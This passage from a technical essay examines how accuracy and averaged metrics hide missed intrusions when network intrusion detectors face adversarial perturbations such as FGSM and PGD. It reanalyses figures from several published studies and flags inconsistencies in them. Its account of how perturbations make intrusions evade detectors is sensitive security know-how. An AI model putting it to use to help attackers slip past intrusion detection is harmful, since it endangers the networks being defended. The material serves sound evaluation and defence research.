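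The check is even stricter when the exact class counts are known, because the number of correctly labelled records in each class must be whole. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a search that tries every possible number of true positives and true negatives and keeps the pairs that reproduce all the reported scores within rounding. If no pair is left, the scores can't come from the described test. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a test set has 50 positives and 150 negatives, and the reported recalls are 84.00% and 94.00%. These imply 42 and 141 correct labels, which give an accuracy of 91.50%. A reported accuracy of 91.33% is therefore impossible, though it looks plausible. The package *mlscorecheck* (2023) automates such searches and has functions for multi-class results.

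A failed check doesn't show which figure is wrong, or whether any is. Many researchers split their data into parts, test on each part in turn and average the scores. Baygin and colleagues show that a valid set of these averages can fail a check designed for a single test set. In earlier work on more than 100 papers about finding blood vessels in retinal images, Fazekas and Kovács concluded that most of the published rankings were based on figures that weren't directly comparable, even though they came from the same test images.

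Arp and colleagues' table on DREBIN contains a small inconsistency that doesn't affect their argument. F1 can never exceed the ordinary average of precision and recall, even when all three are averaged over several runs. For the first dataset they give a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 96.4%, so F1 can be at most about 96.6%, but the table lists 97.0%.

### What the other averages hide

Because of class imbalance, many papers report a different average instead of accuracy. To compare these averages on the example, we need to know which classes the misclassified records were assigned to. Here is one possibility, with clean counts before each arrow and perturbed counts after it. The attacker perturbs only the intrusions, so the benign row stays the same.

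| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled flood | Labelled probe | Labelled escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 7,920 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Flood | 15 → 47 | 1,881 → 1,843 | 4 → 10 | 0 |
| Probe | 6 → 40 | 2 → 20 | 72 → 20 | 0 |
| Privilege escalation | 4 → 16 | 0 | 1 → 4 | 15 → 0 |

These counts give the following scores:

| Measure | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, or weighted recall | 98.88% | 97.83% |
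| Weighted F1 | 98.92% | 97.72% |
| Any-intrusion recall | 98.75% | 94.85% |
| Macro recall | 90.75% | 55.25% |
| Macro F1 | 85.35% | 55.89% |
| Worst-class recall | 75% | 0% |

**Weighted recall** equals accuracy. *Enhanced Feature Extraction for IoT Network Intrusion Detection Using GNNs and KAN* (2026) defines it as the sum of each class's share times its recall, which is the identity above. This weighting favors the largest class, although the paper presents weighting of this kind as a way to account for class imbalance. In Raj and colleagues' main results, the accuracy and recall columns match in every row, so the recall column adds no information. Comparing the two columns is a quick way to find out what a paper means by "recall", which matters for the Bot-IoT results of Papadopoulos and colleagues.

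**Weighted F1** has nearly the same problem. In the example, it falls by 1.2 points and accuracy falls by 1.05. *GTCN-G* (2025) calls accuracy unreliable on imbalanced data and reports weighted F1 as a more comprehensive measure. Moczkodan and Ragab report weighted F1 but don't rely on it, because it is close to 100% for almost every model they tested.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) points out that an additional error can raise weighted F1. A very bad detector might label 10 benign records correctly but mistake 45 floods for probes and 45 probes for floods, giving it a weighted F1 of 10%. If it then labels an eleventh benign record a flood, its weighted F1 rises to 10.4%, because benign records, the only class it handles well, now make up a larger share of the data. Opitz could find no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy.

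**Macro recall** gives each class the same weight. As Opitz notes, it equals the accuracy the detector would have if all classes were the same size and the recall on each stayed the same. It falls clearly in the example, but you can't tell from it which class lost recall. A macro recall of 75% over four classes could mean 75% on each, or 100% on three and 0% on the fourth.

Losing recall on one class also lowers the macro average less as the number of classes grows. Moczkodan and Ragab's test had 13 classes, so the LSTM's 58-point fall in recall on botnet traffic would lower macro recall by only 4.5 points if nothing else changed. Their main measure, macro F1, fell by 2.3 points between the two tests. Averaging classes equally is better than weighting them by size, but a small drop in the average can still hide the loss of nearly all recall on one intrusion type.

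**Macro F1** also takes precision into account, which makes it sensitive to false alarms. Two formulas share this name. One averages the F1 scores of the classes, as in the table above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes and then computes F1 from the two averages. The results differ by less than half a point in the example, but Opitz cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 50 points. Opitz also looked at 42 papers describing shared tasks in language processing and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric.

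F1 can be low even when a detector catches most intrusions. Baygin and colleagues keep recall at 80% and the false alarm rate at 10% while making positives rarer. F1 falls from 84.2% when half the records are positive to 1.6% when one in a thousand is.

Something similar happens in Raj and colleagues' clean results. Their test set has a single record of ARP spoofing, in which an intruder impersonates another device on a local network. On this class, a neural network that they call a CNN had an F1 score of 4.1%, and an LSTM had 9.5%. They conclude that there was too little data for any model to learn from, but both networks must have caught the only spoofing record, because F1 is zero unless a detector correctly identifies at least one. The scores then imply 47 false alarms for the CNN and 19 for the LSTM. The random forest scored 0%, so it missed the record.

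For a given F1 score, recall is at least F1 / (2 − F1), its value when there are no false alarms. The CNN's F1 was 34.3% on 142 records of UDP floods, so its recall could be anywhere from about 21% to 100%.

Moczkodan and Ragab's comparison of models is easy to misread in the same way, because low precision can lower macro F1 even when recall is high. They attribute the low macro F1 of some simpler models to a failure to detect rare classes. But one of these, a plain neural network that classifies each flow on its own, had almost the same macro recall as a random forest, at 77% against 78%. Its macro F1 was 51%, against the forest's 77%, because its precision was 44%, against 77%. The network gave rare labels to many records that belonged to other classes.

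**Worst-class recall** is the measure most sensitive to the loss of a rare class, but it reflects only the class with the lowest recall. Once one class's recall falls to zero, the measure stays at zero even if the detector loses every other class. The lowest recall is usually in one of the smallest classes, where chance affects the result most.

**Any-intrusion recall** is the share of intrusions that raise an alarm of any kind. Moczkodan and Ragab report its complement, the share of intrusions labelled benign, as the missed-attack rate. In the example, four perturbed privilege escalations are labelled "probe", so they still raise alerts even though recall for privilege escalation is zero. Overall any-intrusion recall is also misleading, because 95% of the intrusions are floods. It falls by less than four points, while the share of probes that raise any alarm falls from 92.5% to 50%, and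 the share of privilege escalations from 80% to 20%.

*Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) proposes averaging the recall on benign records and the recall on intrusions, which keeps benign traffic from dominating the score. Floods still dominate it, so in the example the average falls only from 98.9% to 96.9%.

With only a few classes, the simplest solution is to publish recall for each one, as Opitz recommends, along with the full confusion matrix. Readers can then calculate all the averages above. They can also use the class recalls to roughly estimate accuracy on a network with a different traffic mix, if the traffic within each class looks the same there. Precision can't be used this way because it depends on how common the other classes are.

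### Scores on clean and perturbed records

A high score on clean records and a high score on perturbed ones can both be misleading, for unrelated reasons.

The score on clean data counts correct labels but doesn't measure how close each record came to being misclassified. In the three-feature detector from the previous section, the absolute values of the weights add up to 4, so FGSM lowers an intrusion's raw output by 4ε. Two intrusions with raw outputs of 0.3 and 2 each count as one correct detection on clean data, but the first is missed once ε exceeds 0.075 and the second only once ε exceeds 0.5.

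Raj and colleagues' random forest had a clean accuracy of 99.98%, better than the CNN's 99.06%. FGSM at ε = 0.01 reduced the forest's accuracy to 26.8% and the CNN's to 95.5%. Splitting the clean results by class would not have revealed the forest's weakness, because its F1 was at least 96.7% on every class except spoofing, which had only one record.

Accuracy on perturbed records is an average over all of them, so it can hide the loss of an entire intrusion type. The CNN's 95.5% accuracy leaves room for about 11,000 wrong labels, and eight of the eleven intrusion types in the test set have fewer records than that. The CNN could have missed every record of any one of those eight types and still scored 95.5%. A large drop in accuracy can also mislead, because it may come from a single type. If recall on floods in the invented example fell from 99% to 50% and nothing else changed, accuracy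 would drop by more than nine points, although the detector would be as good as before at finding probes and privilege escalation.

The only way to rule out both problems is to measure recall on each class under perturbation. Those recall values can't be calculated from a per-class table for clean records and a single accuracy figure for perturbed ones.

Both omissions seem common in security research. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. They judged that more than half used performance measures that were at least partly inappropriate, and that more than half dealt with attacks on the learning system itself in an at least partly inadequate way. They consider testing against such attacks mandatory. Of the 49 authors who answered their survey, 69% agreed that unsuitable measures are common in the field, and 62% thought the problem was easy to avoid.

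### How much a few records can show

Recall on a rare class is estimated from very few records. Bot-IoT's theft class, for example, has 14 records in Papadopoulos and colleagues' test set. A detector that misses all 14 has a measured recall of 0%, but its recall on further records of the same kind could well be higher.

The exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, asks which values of the true recall are reasonably compatible with the result. If the true recall is r and the records are independent, the chance of missing all 14 is (1 − r)¹⁴. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of r at which this chance is down to 2.5%:

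r = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) = 23.2%

The interval therefore runs from 0% to about 23%. The same calculation for other class sizes gives:

| Records in the class | Interval if none are caught | Interval if all are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% to 97.5% | 2.5% to 100% |
| 3 | 0% to 70.8% | 29.2% to 100% |
| 9 | 0% to 33.6% | 66.4% to 100% |
| 14 | 0% to 23.2% | 76.8% to 100% |
| 20 | 0% to 16.8% | 83.2% to 100% |
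| 80 | 0% to 4.5% | 95.5% to 100% |

A single record is almost no evidence of a model's recall. The random forest missed the one spoofing record in Raj and colleagues' test and the two neural networks caught it, but that isn't enough to rank them on spoofing. *ST-GAT* reports perfect recall on two kinds of denial-of-service intrusion with only 3 and 9 test windows, and rightly advises caution. The true recall on the smaller class could be below 30%. Showing that recall is under 5% takes at least 72 records, even if the model detects none of them.

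The intervals are too narrow if the records aren't independent. Fourteen flows from one staged theft may be so similar that they amount to a single observation. Baygin and colleagues illustrate the effect with 700 measurements of 10 people. Treating the measurements as independent gives an interval for accuracy of 82.9% to 88.1%. Resampling by person, which keeps each person's measurements together, gives a wider interval of 67.7% to 91.6%.

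Small classes can still provide good evidence that a perturbation did harm, because the experimenter tests the same records twice. Baygin and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on one test set, and it works equally well for comparing one detector before and after a perturbation. The test considers only the records whose outcome changed. If the perturbation made no difference, a change from caught to missed would be as likely as the reverse, and fourteen changes in the same direction would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 0.0001. Six are enough to fall below the usual 0.05 threshold, assuming independent records. So a detector that catches all 14 thefts before the perturbation and none after it has almost certainly become worse at finding them, even though its remaining recall could be as high as 23%.

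## Binary detectors under increasing perturbation

elShehaby and Matrawy published both accuracy and recall for five binary detectors at six perturbation sizes, so their results show the gap between the two measures opening step by step. In the most extreme case, a detector that caught 99.9% of intrusions on clean records ended up catching none, and its accuracy was still 80%.

### Five detectors, six perturbation sizes

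The detectors are fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. They have from one to five hidden layers, the layers between input and output. elShehaby and Matrawy trained them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 after removing extreme values, standardising the features and discarding some that largely duplicated others, which left 78 inputs. They then applied FGSM to the test data, raising ε from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.02. Each cell below gives accuracy first and recall second, in percent:

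| Hidden layers | ε = 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.8 | 98.6 / 93.3 | 93.9 / 70.0 |
| 2 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.5 / 97.8 | 97.7 / 88.5 | 90.6 / 53.3 |
| 3 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.0 / 95.6 | 88.6 / 43.1 | 85.7 / 28.5 |
| 4 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.0 / 95.4 | 90.8 / 53.9 | 86.5 / 32.5 |
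| 5 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 98.2 / 91.5 | 91.8 / 59.2 | 84.9 / 24.6 | 80.0 / 0.0 |

Up to ε = 0.04, only the five-layer network loses more than about 0.1 percentage points of recall. At larger ε, recall can drop abruptly. Between 0.06 and 0.08, the three-layer network's recall falls from 95.6% to 43.1%, while its accuracy falls only from 99.0% to 88.6%.

Linear interpolation between neighbouring results suggests that recall falls below 50% at roughly ε = 0.065 for the five-layer network, 0.077 for the three-layer network and 0.084 for the four-layer network. The one-layer and two-layer networks stay above 50% throughout. The curves are steep, so these estimates could be off by several thousandths, but the crossings must lie between 0.06 and 0.08 for five and three layers, and between 0.08 and 0.1 for four. Accuracy at each crossing would be about 90%.

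elShehaby and Matrawy don't break recall down by intrusion type, so the misses may be concentrated in a few types.

### Working out the mix of records

The paper doesn't give the share of intrusions in its test set, but the published figures determine it. If false alarms are negligible, every error is a missed intrusion, so

intrusion share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall)

At ε = 0.1, this gives an estimated share of attack records of 20.3% for the one-layer network, 20.1% for the two-layer network and 20.0% for the other three. The precision figures imply a few false alarms, and allowing for them lowers the one-layer estimate to 20.1%. The five results are therefore consistent with a single test set in which about 80% of records are benign.

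The five-layer network's 80.0% is thus the accuracy floor described earlier. The paper gives its precision at this point as 0.000. Precision is undefined when a detector raises no alarms, and evaluation software often prints that as zero. This network already raised almost no false alarms at ε = 0.08, so it probably labelled every record benign here.

In the 2021 binary test on Bot-IoT by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where benign records are far scarcer, the floor would be close to zero.

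### Which records did FGSM change?

Precision gives a clue to how elShehaby and Matrawy ran the attack. It holds steady or rises as ε grows, with two exceptions. It dips by 0.2 points in the three-layer network at ε = 0.08, and the pattern ends in the five-layer network once that network stops flagging anything. Precision and recall together give the number of false alarms per 1,000 intrusions in the test set. Between ε = 0 and ε = 0.1, this number falls from about 5 to about 1 in the two-layer network, from about 4 to almost none in the three-layer and four-layer networks, and by about half in the one-layer network.

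This fall fits neither of the obvious designs, changing only the intrusions or pushing every record away from its true label. If only the intrusions were changed, the three-layer network would have about 4 false alarms beside 285 detections, giving a precision of 98.6%, but the paper reports 100.0%.

The experiment may instead have used the detector's predictions as labels, which would push existing false alarms back toward benign. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), a follow-up, used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose FGSM function uses the model's own predictions if the experimenter supplies no labels. But FGSM would then also push every correctly classified benign record toward the intrusion label. In the three-layer network at ε = 0.1, fewer than one benign record in 28,000 can have crossed the threshold, while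 more than 70% of the intrusions crossed it in the other direction. That is possible if the benign records started much further from the threshold.

A targeted attack that pushed every record toward the benign label would explain the figures more easily, but the 2025 paper doesn't mention one. Its formula uses the true label, and its description of the procedure doesn't specify which test records FGSM changed.

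The uncertainty hardly affects recall, because the networks detected virtually every intrusion on clean records and, as shown earlier, all these versions of FGSM move a detected intrusion in the same direction when there are only two classes. It affects accuracy more, since an attack that also turned benign records into false alarms could have pushed accuracy below 80%.

### The digit test

elShehaby and Matrawy ran the same five designs on MNIST, where the ten digits are about equally common. No single class is large enough to keep accuracy up there, and at ε = 0.1 accuracy and recall have fallen together:

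| Hidden layers | Clean accuracy and recall | Accuracy and recall at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.3% | 35.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 87.4% | 47.9% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 50.1% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 45.1% |

Accuracy and recall agree to three decimal places in all 30 combinations of depth and ε. MNIST isn't perfectly balanced, so the plain average of the ten recalls would normally differ slightly from accuracy, and the recall column is probably weighted recall, which equals accuracy by definition. The plain average should still be close to accuracy because the classes are similar in size.

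The paper's accuracy figures don't support its conclusion that depth has little effect on digits but a large one on intrusion detection. At ε = 0.1, the best and worst networks differ in accuracy by 14.8 points on digits and 13.9 points on intrusion detection. The direction of the effect differs, since the deeper digit networks did better than the one-layer network. Depth looks much more important for intrusion detection only when measured by recall, which varies by 70 points among the detectors.

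There are other reasons to treat the comparison cautiously. Small networks usually classify more than 97% of MNIST digits correctly, so these were poor digit classifiers before the attack. The two datasets also use different scales, so a change of 0.1 in a normalised pixel isn't equivalent to a change of 0.1 standard deviations in a byte rate.

### Does depth make a detector easier to fool?

elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the shallow detectors' resilience partly to their small number of inputs. They also argue that each added layer makes a network much more complex relative to its input, and so easier to fool. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Deeper networks might respond more steeply to changes in the features, or their intrusion scores might start closer to the threshold. Measuring gradients and margins would distinguish between these possibilities, but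 the paper reports neither.

The design also changes width along with depth. The numbers of units in the hidden layers, and the total numbers of adjustable parameters calculated from them, are:

| Hidden layers | Units in each | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 5,121 |
| 2 | 64, 128 | 13,505 |
| 3 | 64, 128, 128 | 30,017 |
| 4 | 64, 128, 512, 128 | 145,217 |
| 5 | 64, 128, 512, 128, 64 | 153,409 |

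Neither size nor depth alone explains the results. The four-layer network kept more of its recall than the three-layer one at ε = 0.08 and 0.1, although it is deeper and has almost five times as many parameters. The five-layer network lost all its recall, although it has only 6% more parameters than the four-layer one. Separating their effects would require testing networks of different depths with the same number of parameters, and networks of the same depth with different widths.

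Chance is another possible factor. Networks with the same design can differ after training because their random starting weights differ, and the 2025 paper reports no repeated training runs. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained one detector design five times with different starting weights and data samples. Under a strong attack at ε = 0.5, its recall ranged from 7.1% to 31.5%. Variation that large could easily reverse the ranking of the three-layer and four-layer networks, which are only four points apart at ε = 0.1. The 70-point difference between one layer and five is harder to attribute to chance. If neither depth nor width mattered, an order this close to steadily falling recall would occur about 4% of the time (5 of the 120 possible orders).

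The follow-up study by elShehaby and Matrawy makes it less likely that the general trend is due to chance. They tested about 2,200 configurations on a corrected version of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, varying the number of features, the activation function and the attack method. On average, deeper networks were again easier to fool with FGSM, PGD and a similar multi-step method. However, width still changed with depth, so this study has the same confound.

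The follow-up also uses a different measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of perturbed records whose label changes from right to wrong. The clean results with 12 features imply that only about 6% of the test records were intrusions. If FGSM perturbed the whole test set, a success rate of 6% could mean that every intrusion was missed, while at 30% most of the errors would have to be false alarms. The follow-up doesn't report recall under attack, so its results can't confirm that deeper networks miss more intrusions.

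The networks in the follow-up may also have resisted the attack partly because it failed to find changes that would have worked. The least vulnerable networks used ReLU, which outputs zero for any negative input and so has a zero gradient there. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that these zeros hide useful directions from the attacker. An attacker who didn't rely on gradients might do better.

### A much more robust detector at the same ε

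Zaro's results look very different. Zaro trained binary detectors on a corrected release of CICIDS2017 and set each one's threshold so that about 1% of benign records would raise an alarm. The attacks changed only intrusion records, and only 42 features that an attacker might influence. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights across successive groups of features, recall averaged over five training runs was:

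| Perturbation | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random increases and decreases | 99.9% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| FGSM, computed on a stand-in network | 99.9% | 99.7% | 78.9% |
| PGD, with full access to the detector | 99.7% | 97.0% | 22.0% |

At ε = 0.1, this detector caught almost everything, while elShehaby and Matrawy's five-layer network caught nothing. The stand-in made FGSM weaker, but that can't fully explain the difference, because PGD with full access also had little effect at 0.1. The choice of dataset doesn't seem to explain it either. When Zaro repeated the main experiment on a corrected release of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the convolutional network's recall was still 96.3% under the most damaging attack with ε up to 0.2.

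Scaling is a more likely reason. Zaro took logarithms of the features before standardising them, whereas elShehaby and Matrawy standardised the original values, and a few extreme values can make the standard deviation very large. Suppose 999 flows carry 1,000 bytes per second and one carries 100 million. The standard deviation is then about 3.2 million, so a change of 0.1 in the standardised value adds or subtracts roughly 316,000 bytes per second, more than 300 times the usual rate. On Zaro's scale, the same change would raise or lower a typical feature by a factor of about 1.4. The real features are less extreme than this example, but elShehaby and Matrawy's scaled values reached around ±1,000 even after they had removed outliers.

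The threshold probably matters too. elShehaby and Matrawy's one-layer network had a false alarm rate of about 0.15% on clean records. Zaro's detectors raised more false alarms, so an intrusion's score had to fall further before they missed it.

At ε = 0.5, Zaro's figures show the usual gap between accuracy and recall. With 40,000 benign records and 14,642 intrusions in the test set, the convolutional network's accuracy, which Zaro doesn't report, would be about 93.6% under FGSM and 78.3% under PGD. Yet under PGD the network misses almost four in five intrusions. Zaro regards changes this large as a stress test and doubts that a real attacker could make them.

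Floods make up about two-thirds of Zaro's intrusion records, so they dominate the overall recall. Under the most damaging attack with ε up to 0.2, the convolutional network caught 90.9% of all intrusions, but its recall was 84.7% when Zaro weighted six intrusion families equally. Zaro's neural detectors were weakest on botnet traffic and web intrusions, two of the smallest families.

### Misses that were there before the attack

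Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, tested detectors that read messages on a car's internal network. They perturbed benign and malicious messages separately, so false alarms can be traced to the benign messages and misses to the malicious ones. In an intrusion that fakes the engine temperature, one neural network missed all 88 malicious messages both before and after perturbation. They describe the result after perturbation as a complete failure under attack, although the perturbation had not added any misses.

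FGSM may have had very little effect on this network. In each of the five intrusion scenarios with reported misses, the network missed as many malicious messages when FGSM could change each byte by 5 as when the limit was 1. For messages that fake the speedometer reading, it missed 24.5% of the originals and 21.2% of the perturbed ones. These rates give no sign that FGSM helped malicious messages evade detection, but they don't show that it improved detection either, because the two sets differ in size.

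The same problem limits how much another result supports elShehaby and Matrawy's. Coutinho, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, tested networks that store binary patterns in memory tables instead of learning numerical weights. On the CICIDS data, two kinds of binary detector averaged 84% accuracy after perturbation while labelling 85% and 87% of the intrusions benign. These averages combine FGSM at ε = 0.3 with two kinds of random noise, and they include intrusions that the detectors already missed on clean records. They are good evidence that a detector with 84% accuracy can miss most intrusions, but they don't show how many of those misses FGSM caused.

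## The Bot-IoT experiment and what its recall figure measures

In 2021, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran FGSM against a binary detector and a five-class detector, both on Bot-IoT, and knew of no earlier work that had used the dataset for such tests. Their most striking result is the binary detector's 92.7% accuracy and 56.3% recall. Benign records are so rare in Bot-IoT that these figures can't both be right under the usual definitions of accuracy and recall, although the gap resembles the one that elShehaby and Matrawy found on company traffic.

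### The data, the detectors and the perturbation

Bot-IoT's creators released a 5% sample of its 73 million records, already split into training and test sets:

| Class | Training records | Test records | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed flood (DDoS) | 1,541,315 | 385,309 | 52.5% |
| Other flood (DoS) | 1,320,148 | 330,112 | 45.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 72,919 | 18,163 | 2.5% |
| Benign | 370 | 107 | 0.015% |
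| Information theft | 65 | 14 | 0.002% |

The paper lists 370 theft records for training, the same number as for benign traffic, but its total leaves room for only 65.

The detectors take the ten features that the dataset's creators picked as the most informative. Four are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the durations of aggregated records. Two are packet rates, one for each direction. Two count inbound connections, one by source address and the other by destination address. The last two are a code for the state of the connection and a sequence number from Argus, the tool that produced the records.

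Both networks have hidden layers of 20, 60, 80 and 90 units. Every output, including the binary detector's two, passes through its own sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. A record can score 0.45 for intrusion and 0.30 for benign, or above 0.5 for both.

Papadopoulos and colleagues perturbed the test set with the CleverHans software, raising ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The scaled features run from −1 to 1, so at ε = 1 each one moves by half its original range. The code listing in the journal version sets no clipping limits, so a feature that starts at 1 can end at 2.

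### The results at ε = 1

| Detector | Perturbation | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | None | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.016 |
| Binary | Targeted | 0.927 | 0.895 | 0.563 | 0.151 |
| Binary | Untargeted | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 1.080 |
| Five-class | None | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.045 |
| Five-class | Targeted | 0.421 | 0.312 | 0.493 | 1.764 |
| Five-class | Untargeted | 0.141 | 0.153 | 0.249 | 2.403 |

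Papadopoulos and colleagues argue from the targeted binary result that an organisation that accepts a detector because its accuracy is above 90% runs a greater risk that an intruder will use FGSM to get past it. The warning is sound in general, and the detectors in the previous section support it, but this experiment does not.

### Why the figures conflict

The test set has 733,598 intrusions and 107 benign records. By the identity derived earlier, a detector that catches 56.3% of the intrusions and labels every benign record correctly has an accuracy of 56.3%. The benign records can add at most 0.015 percentage points to the accuracy, but reaching 92.7% would take 36. An accuracy of 92.7% means that the detector missed about 53,500 intrusions, or 7.3%, whereas a recall of 56.3% would mean that it missed about 320,600.

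The reported precision of 89.5% is also inconsistent with the record counts. There are only 107 benign records, so there can be at most 107 false alarms. If the detector caught 56.3% of the 733,598 intrusions, its precision would be at least 99.97%. For precision to be as low as 89.5% with 107 false alarms, the detector would have to catch only about 900 intrusions.

The 56.3% figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because the paper repeats it in its discussion and the reported F1 score of 0.690 is within about 0.001 of the value calculated from the printed precision and recall.

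The same paper also reports a model whose accuracy and recall are consistent with each other. Before turning to neural networks, Papadopoulos and colleagues trained a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary in feature space, on the same dataset. They report an accuracy of 85.897%, a recall of 85.895% and a precision of 100%. If that model labelled all the benign records correctly, the identity implies that accuracy and recall should differ by 0.002 percentage points, as they do in the table.

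Could the neural network's scores come from a different test set, perhaps one with more benign traffic? Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the mix:

intrusion share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

For the targeted perturbation this gives 14.5% intrusions, and for the untargeted one 50.4%. No single test set can produce both rows.

Two other pieces of evidence favor the accuracy figure over the recall figure. The first is the paper's description of its confusion matrices. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the untargeted perturbation produced more missed intrusions than the targeted one. Since both tests used the same intrusions, recall must have been lower under the untargeted perturbation, but the table lists it as 0.771, compared with 0.563 under the targeted one. The accuracies imply roughly 170,000 misses for the untargeted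 perturbation and 53,500 for the targeted one, which is consistent with the description.

The other is the reported loss of 0.151. The paper doesn't name its loss function, but if it was cross-entropy, the usual choice, every record for which the model scores the wrong label higher adds at least ln 2, or 0.693, to the total. Missing 43.7% of the intrusions would therefore make the average loss at least 0.30, about twice the reported figure, while missing 7.3% would make it at least 0.05.

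### What else the figure might be

Machine learning software can report several kinds of recall, and at least two don't match the 0.563 reported here. Weighted recall equals accuracy, so it would be 0.927. For recall on the benign class, the closest possible values are 0.561 (60 of 107 records correct) and 0.570 (61 correct).

An equal average of recall over the two classes comes closer to 0.563 but can't match it exactly. If the detector caught 92.7% of the intrusions and labelled about a fifth of the benign records correctly, the average would be about 0.56. But 21 correct benign records give at most 0.562, and 22 give at least 0.566. Precision rules out an equal average more decisively, since it would be about 0.50 if averaged the same way. Nearly every alarm would be genuine, but only about 21 of some 53,500 benign labels would be right.

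Alternatively, the software may have applied a cut-off of 0.5 to the intrusion score when it computed recall, but used the higher of the two scores when it computed accuracy. An intrusion record with scores of 0.45 for intrusion and 0.30 for benign would then count as correct for accuracy but as a miss for recall. This would reconcile accuracy with recall, but precision would remain above 99.9% because there could still be at most 107 false alarms.

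All three figures are possible if the cut-off is applied to both outputs and the results are pooled. Papadopoulos and colleagues built their network in Keras, the neural network interface of Google's TensorFlow library. According to TensorFlow, Keras's recall function uses a threshold of 0.5 by default and covers all classes unless the user specifies one. MindSpore's *Function Differences with tf.keras.metrics.Recall*, a guide for programmers switching to that rival library, gives an example with five records and three classes. Keras treats the fifteen scores as separate yes-or-no decisions and returns a recall of 60%. MindSpore's function averages the recalls of the three classes and returns 83%. Taking the highest score for each record gives an accuracy of 80%, which the guide doesn't calculate.

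In the pooled version, recall is the share of records whose true class scores above 0.5. A false positive is a wrong class that scores above 0.5, so an intrusion with a high benign score counts as one. False positives are then no longer limited to 107. Here is one invented distribution that reproduces the targeted binary result:

| Share of records | True-class score | Wrong-class score | Label from the higher score |
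|---|---|---|---|
| 56.3% | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Right |
| 36.4% | Below 0.5, but the higher | Below 0.5 | Right |
| 0.7% | Below 0.5 | Below 0.5, but the higher | Wrong |
| 6.6% | Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Wrong |

Accuracy is 56.3 + 36.4 = 92.7%. Pooled recall is 56.3%, and pooled precision is 56.3 / (56.3 + 6.6) = 89.5%.

This is a conjecture, since Papadopoulos and colleagues don't say which function computed their scores. Fitting one row is also weak evidence, because the distribution can be adjusted to fit many combinations of figures. The clean results are a better test. The paper gives one count for the binary detector on clean data, 2,955 intrusions labelled benign. Ordinary precision would then be at least 99.98%, but the reported figure is 99.6%. If nearly every clean record has one score above 0.5 and one below, each error counts as both a missed true class and a falsely accepted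 wrong class. Pooled precision and recall then both equal accuracy, and 2,955 errors put all three at 99.6%, as in the table. The three scores in the untargeted row are also nearly equal, between 0.768 and 0.771.

The reported loss of 0.151 is too low for this conjecture if it was binary cross-entropy averaged over the two outputs. Scores this far on the wrong side of 0.5 would make that loss at least 0.174. The conjecture can therefore be right only if the loss was calculated differently, for example as cross-entropy after rescaling the scores to add up to 1.

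If the conjecture is right, the 56.3% is very nearly the share of intrusions that still score above 0.5 on the intrusion output, because almost every test record is an intrusion. A detector that raised an alarm only above that score would miss about 44% of intrusions, but its accuracy would also be only about 56%. The 92.7% accuracy belongs to a detector that picks whichever class has the higher score. Neither rule gives a detector that has high accuracy while missing almost half the intrusions.

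Readers can check these figures against the confusion matrix for the targeted binary test. About 320,600 intrusions labelled benign would support the printed recall, while about 53,500 would support the accuracy.

### What the targeted perturbation aimed at

Another problem with the targeted results is that the printed call to CleverHans supplies no label, only a switch between the targeted and untargeted forms. An attacker would normally choose benign as the target. CleverHans needs a label to compute a loss, and its older interface used the model's own prediction by default, according to CleverHans' *attacks module*. A later port of the function to another library, in IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/fast_gradient_method.py* (2025), has the same default and reverses the sign of the loss when the user switches to the targeted form.

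If Papadopoulos and colleagues changed only the switch, their targeted perturbation pushed each record toward the label it already had, which would not help an intruder. That would explain why accuracy hardly moved until ε reached 0.8, and why the targeted form did less damage than the untargeted one to both detectors. Accuracy could still fall at ε = 1, because a gradient measured at the starting point poorly predicts the effect of a step across half of each feature's range. The earlier comparison of the two accuracies also suggested that benign wasn't the target for many intrusions. But the listing shows only the untargeted call, and the researchers may have added labels for the targeted call.

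The untargeted perturbation may also have been weaker than intended. The listing passes CleverHans the output of the network's last layer, which the paper describes as a sigmoid layer, but CleverHans expects raw outputs. If that layer included the sigmoid, very confident scores could have produced gradients that rounded to zero, leaving some records unchanged.

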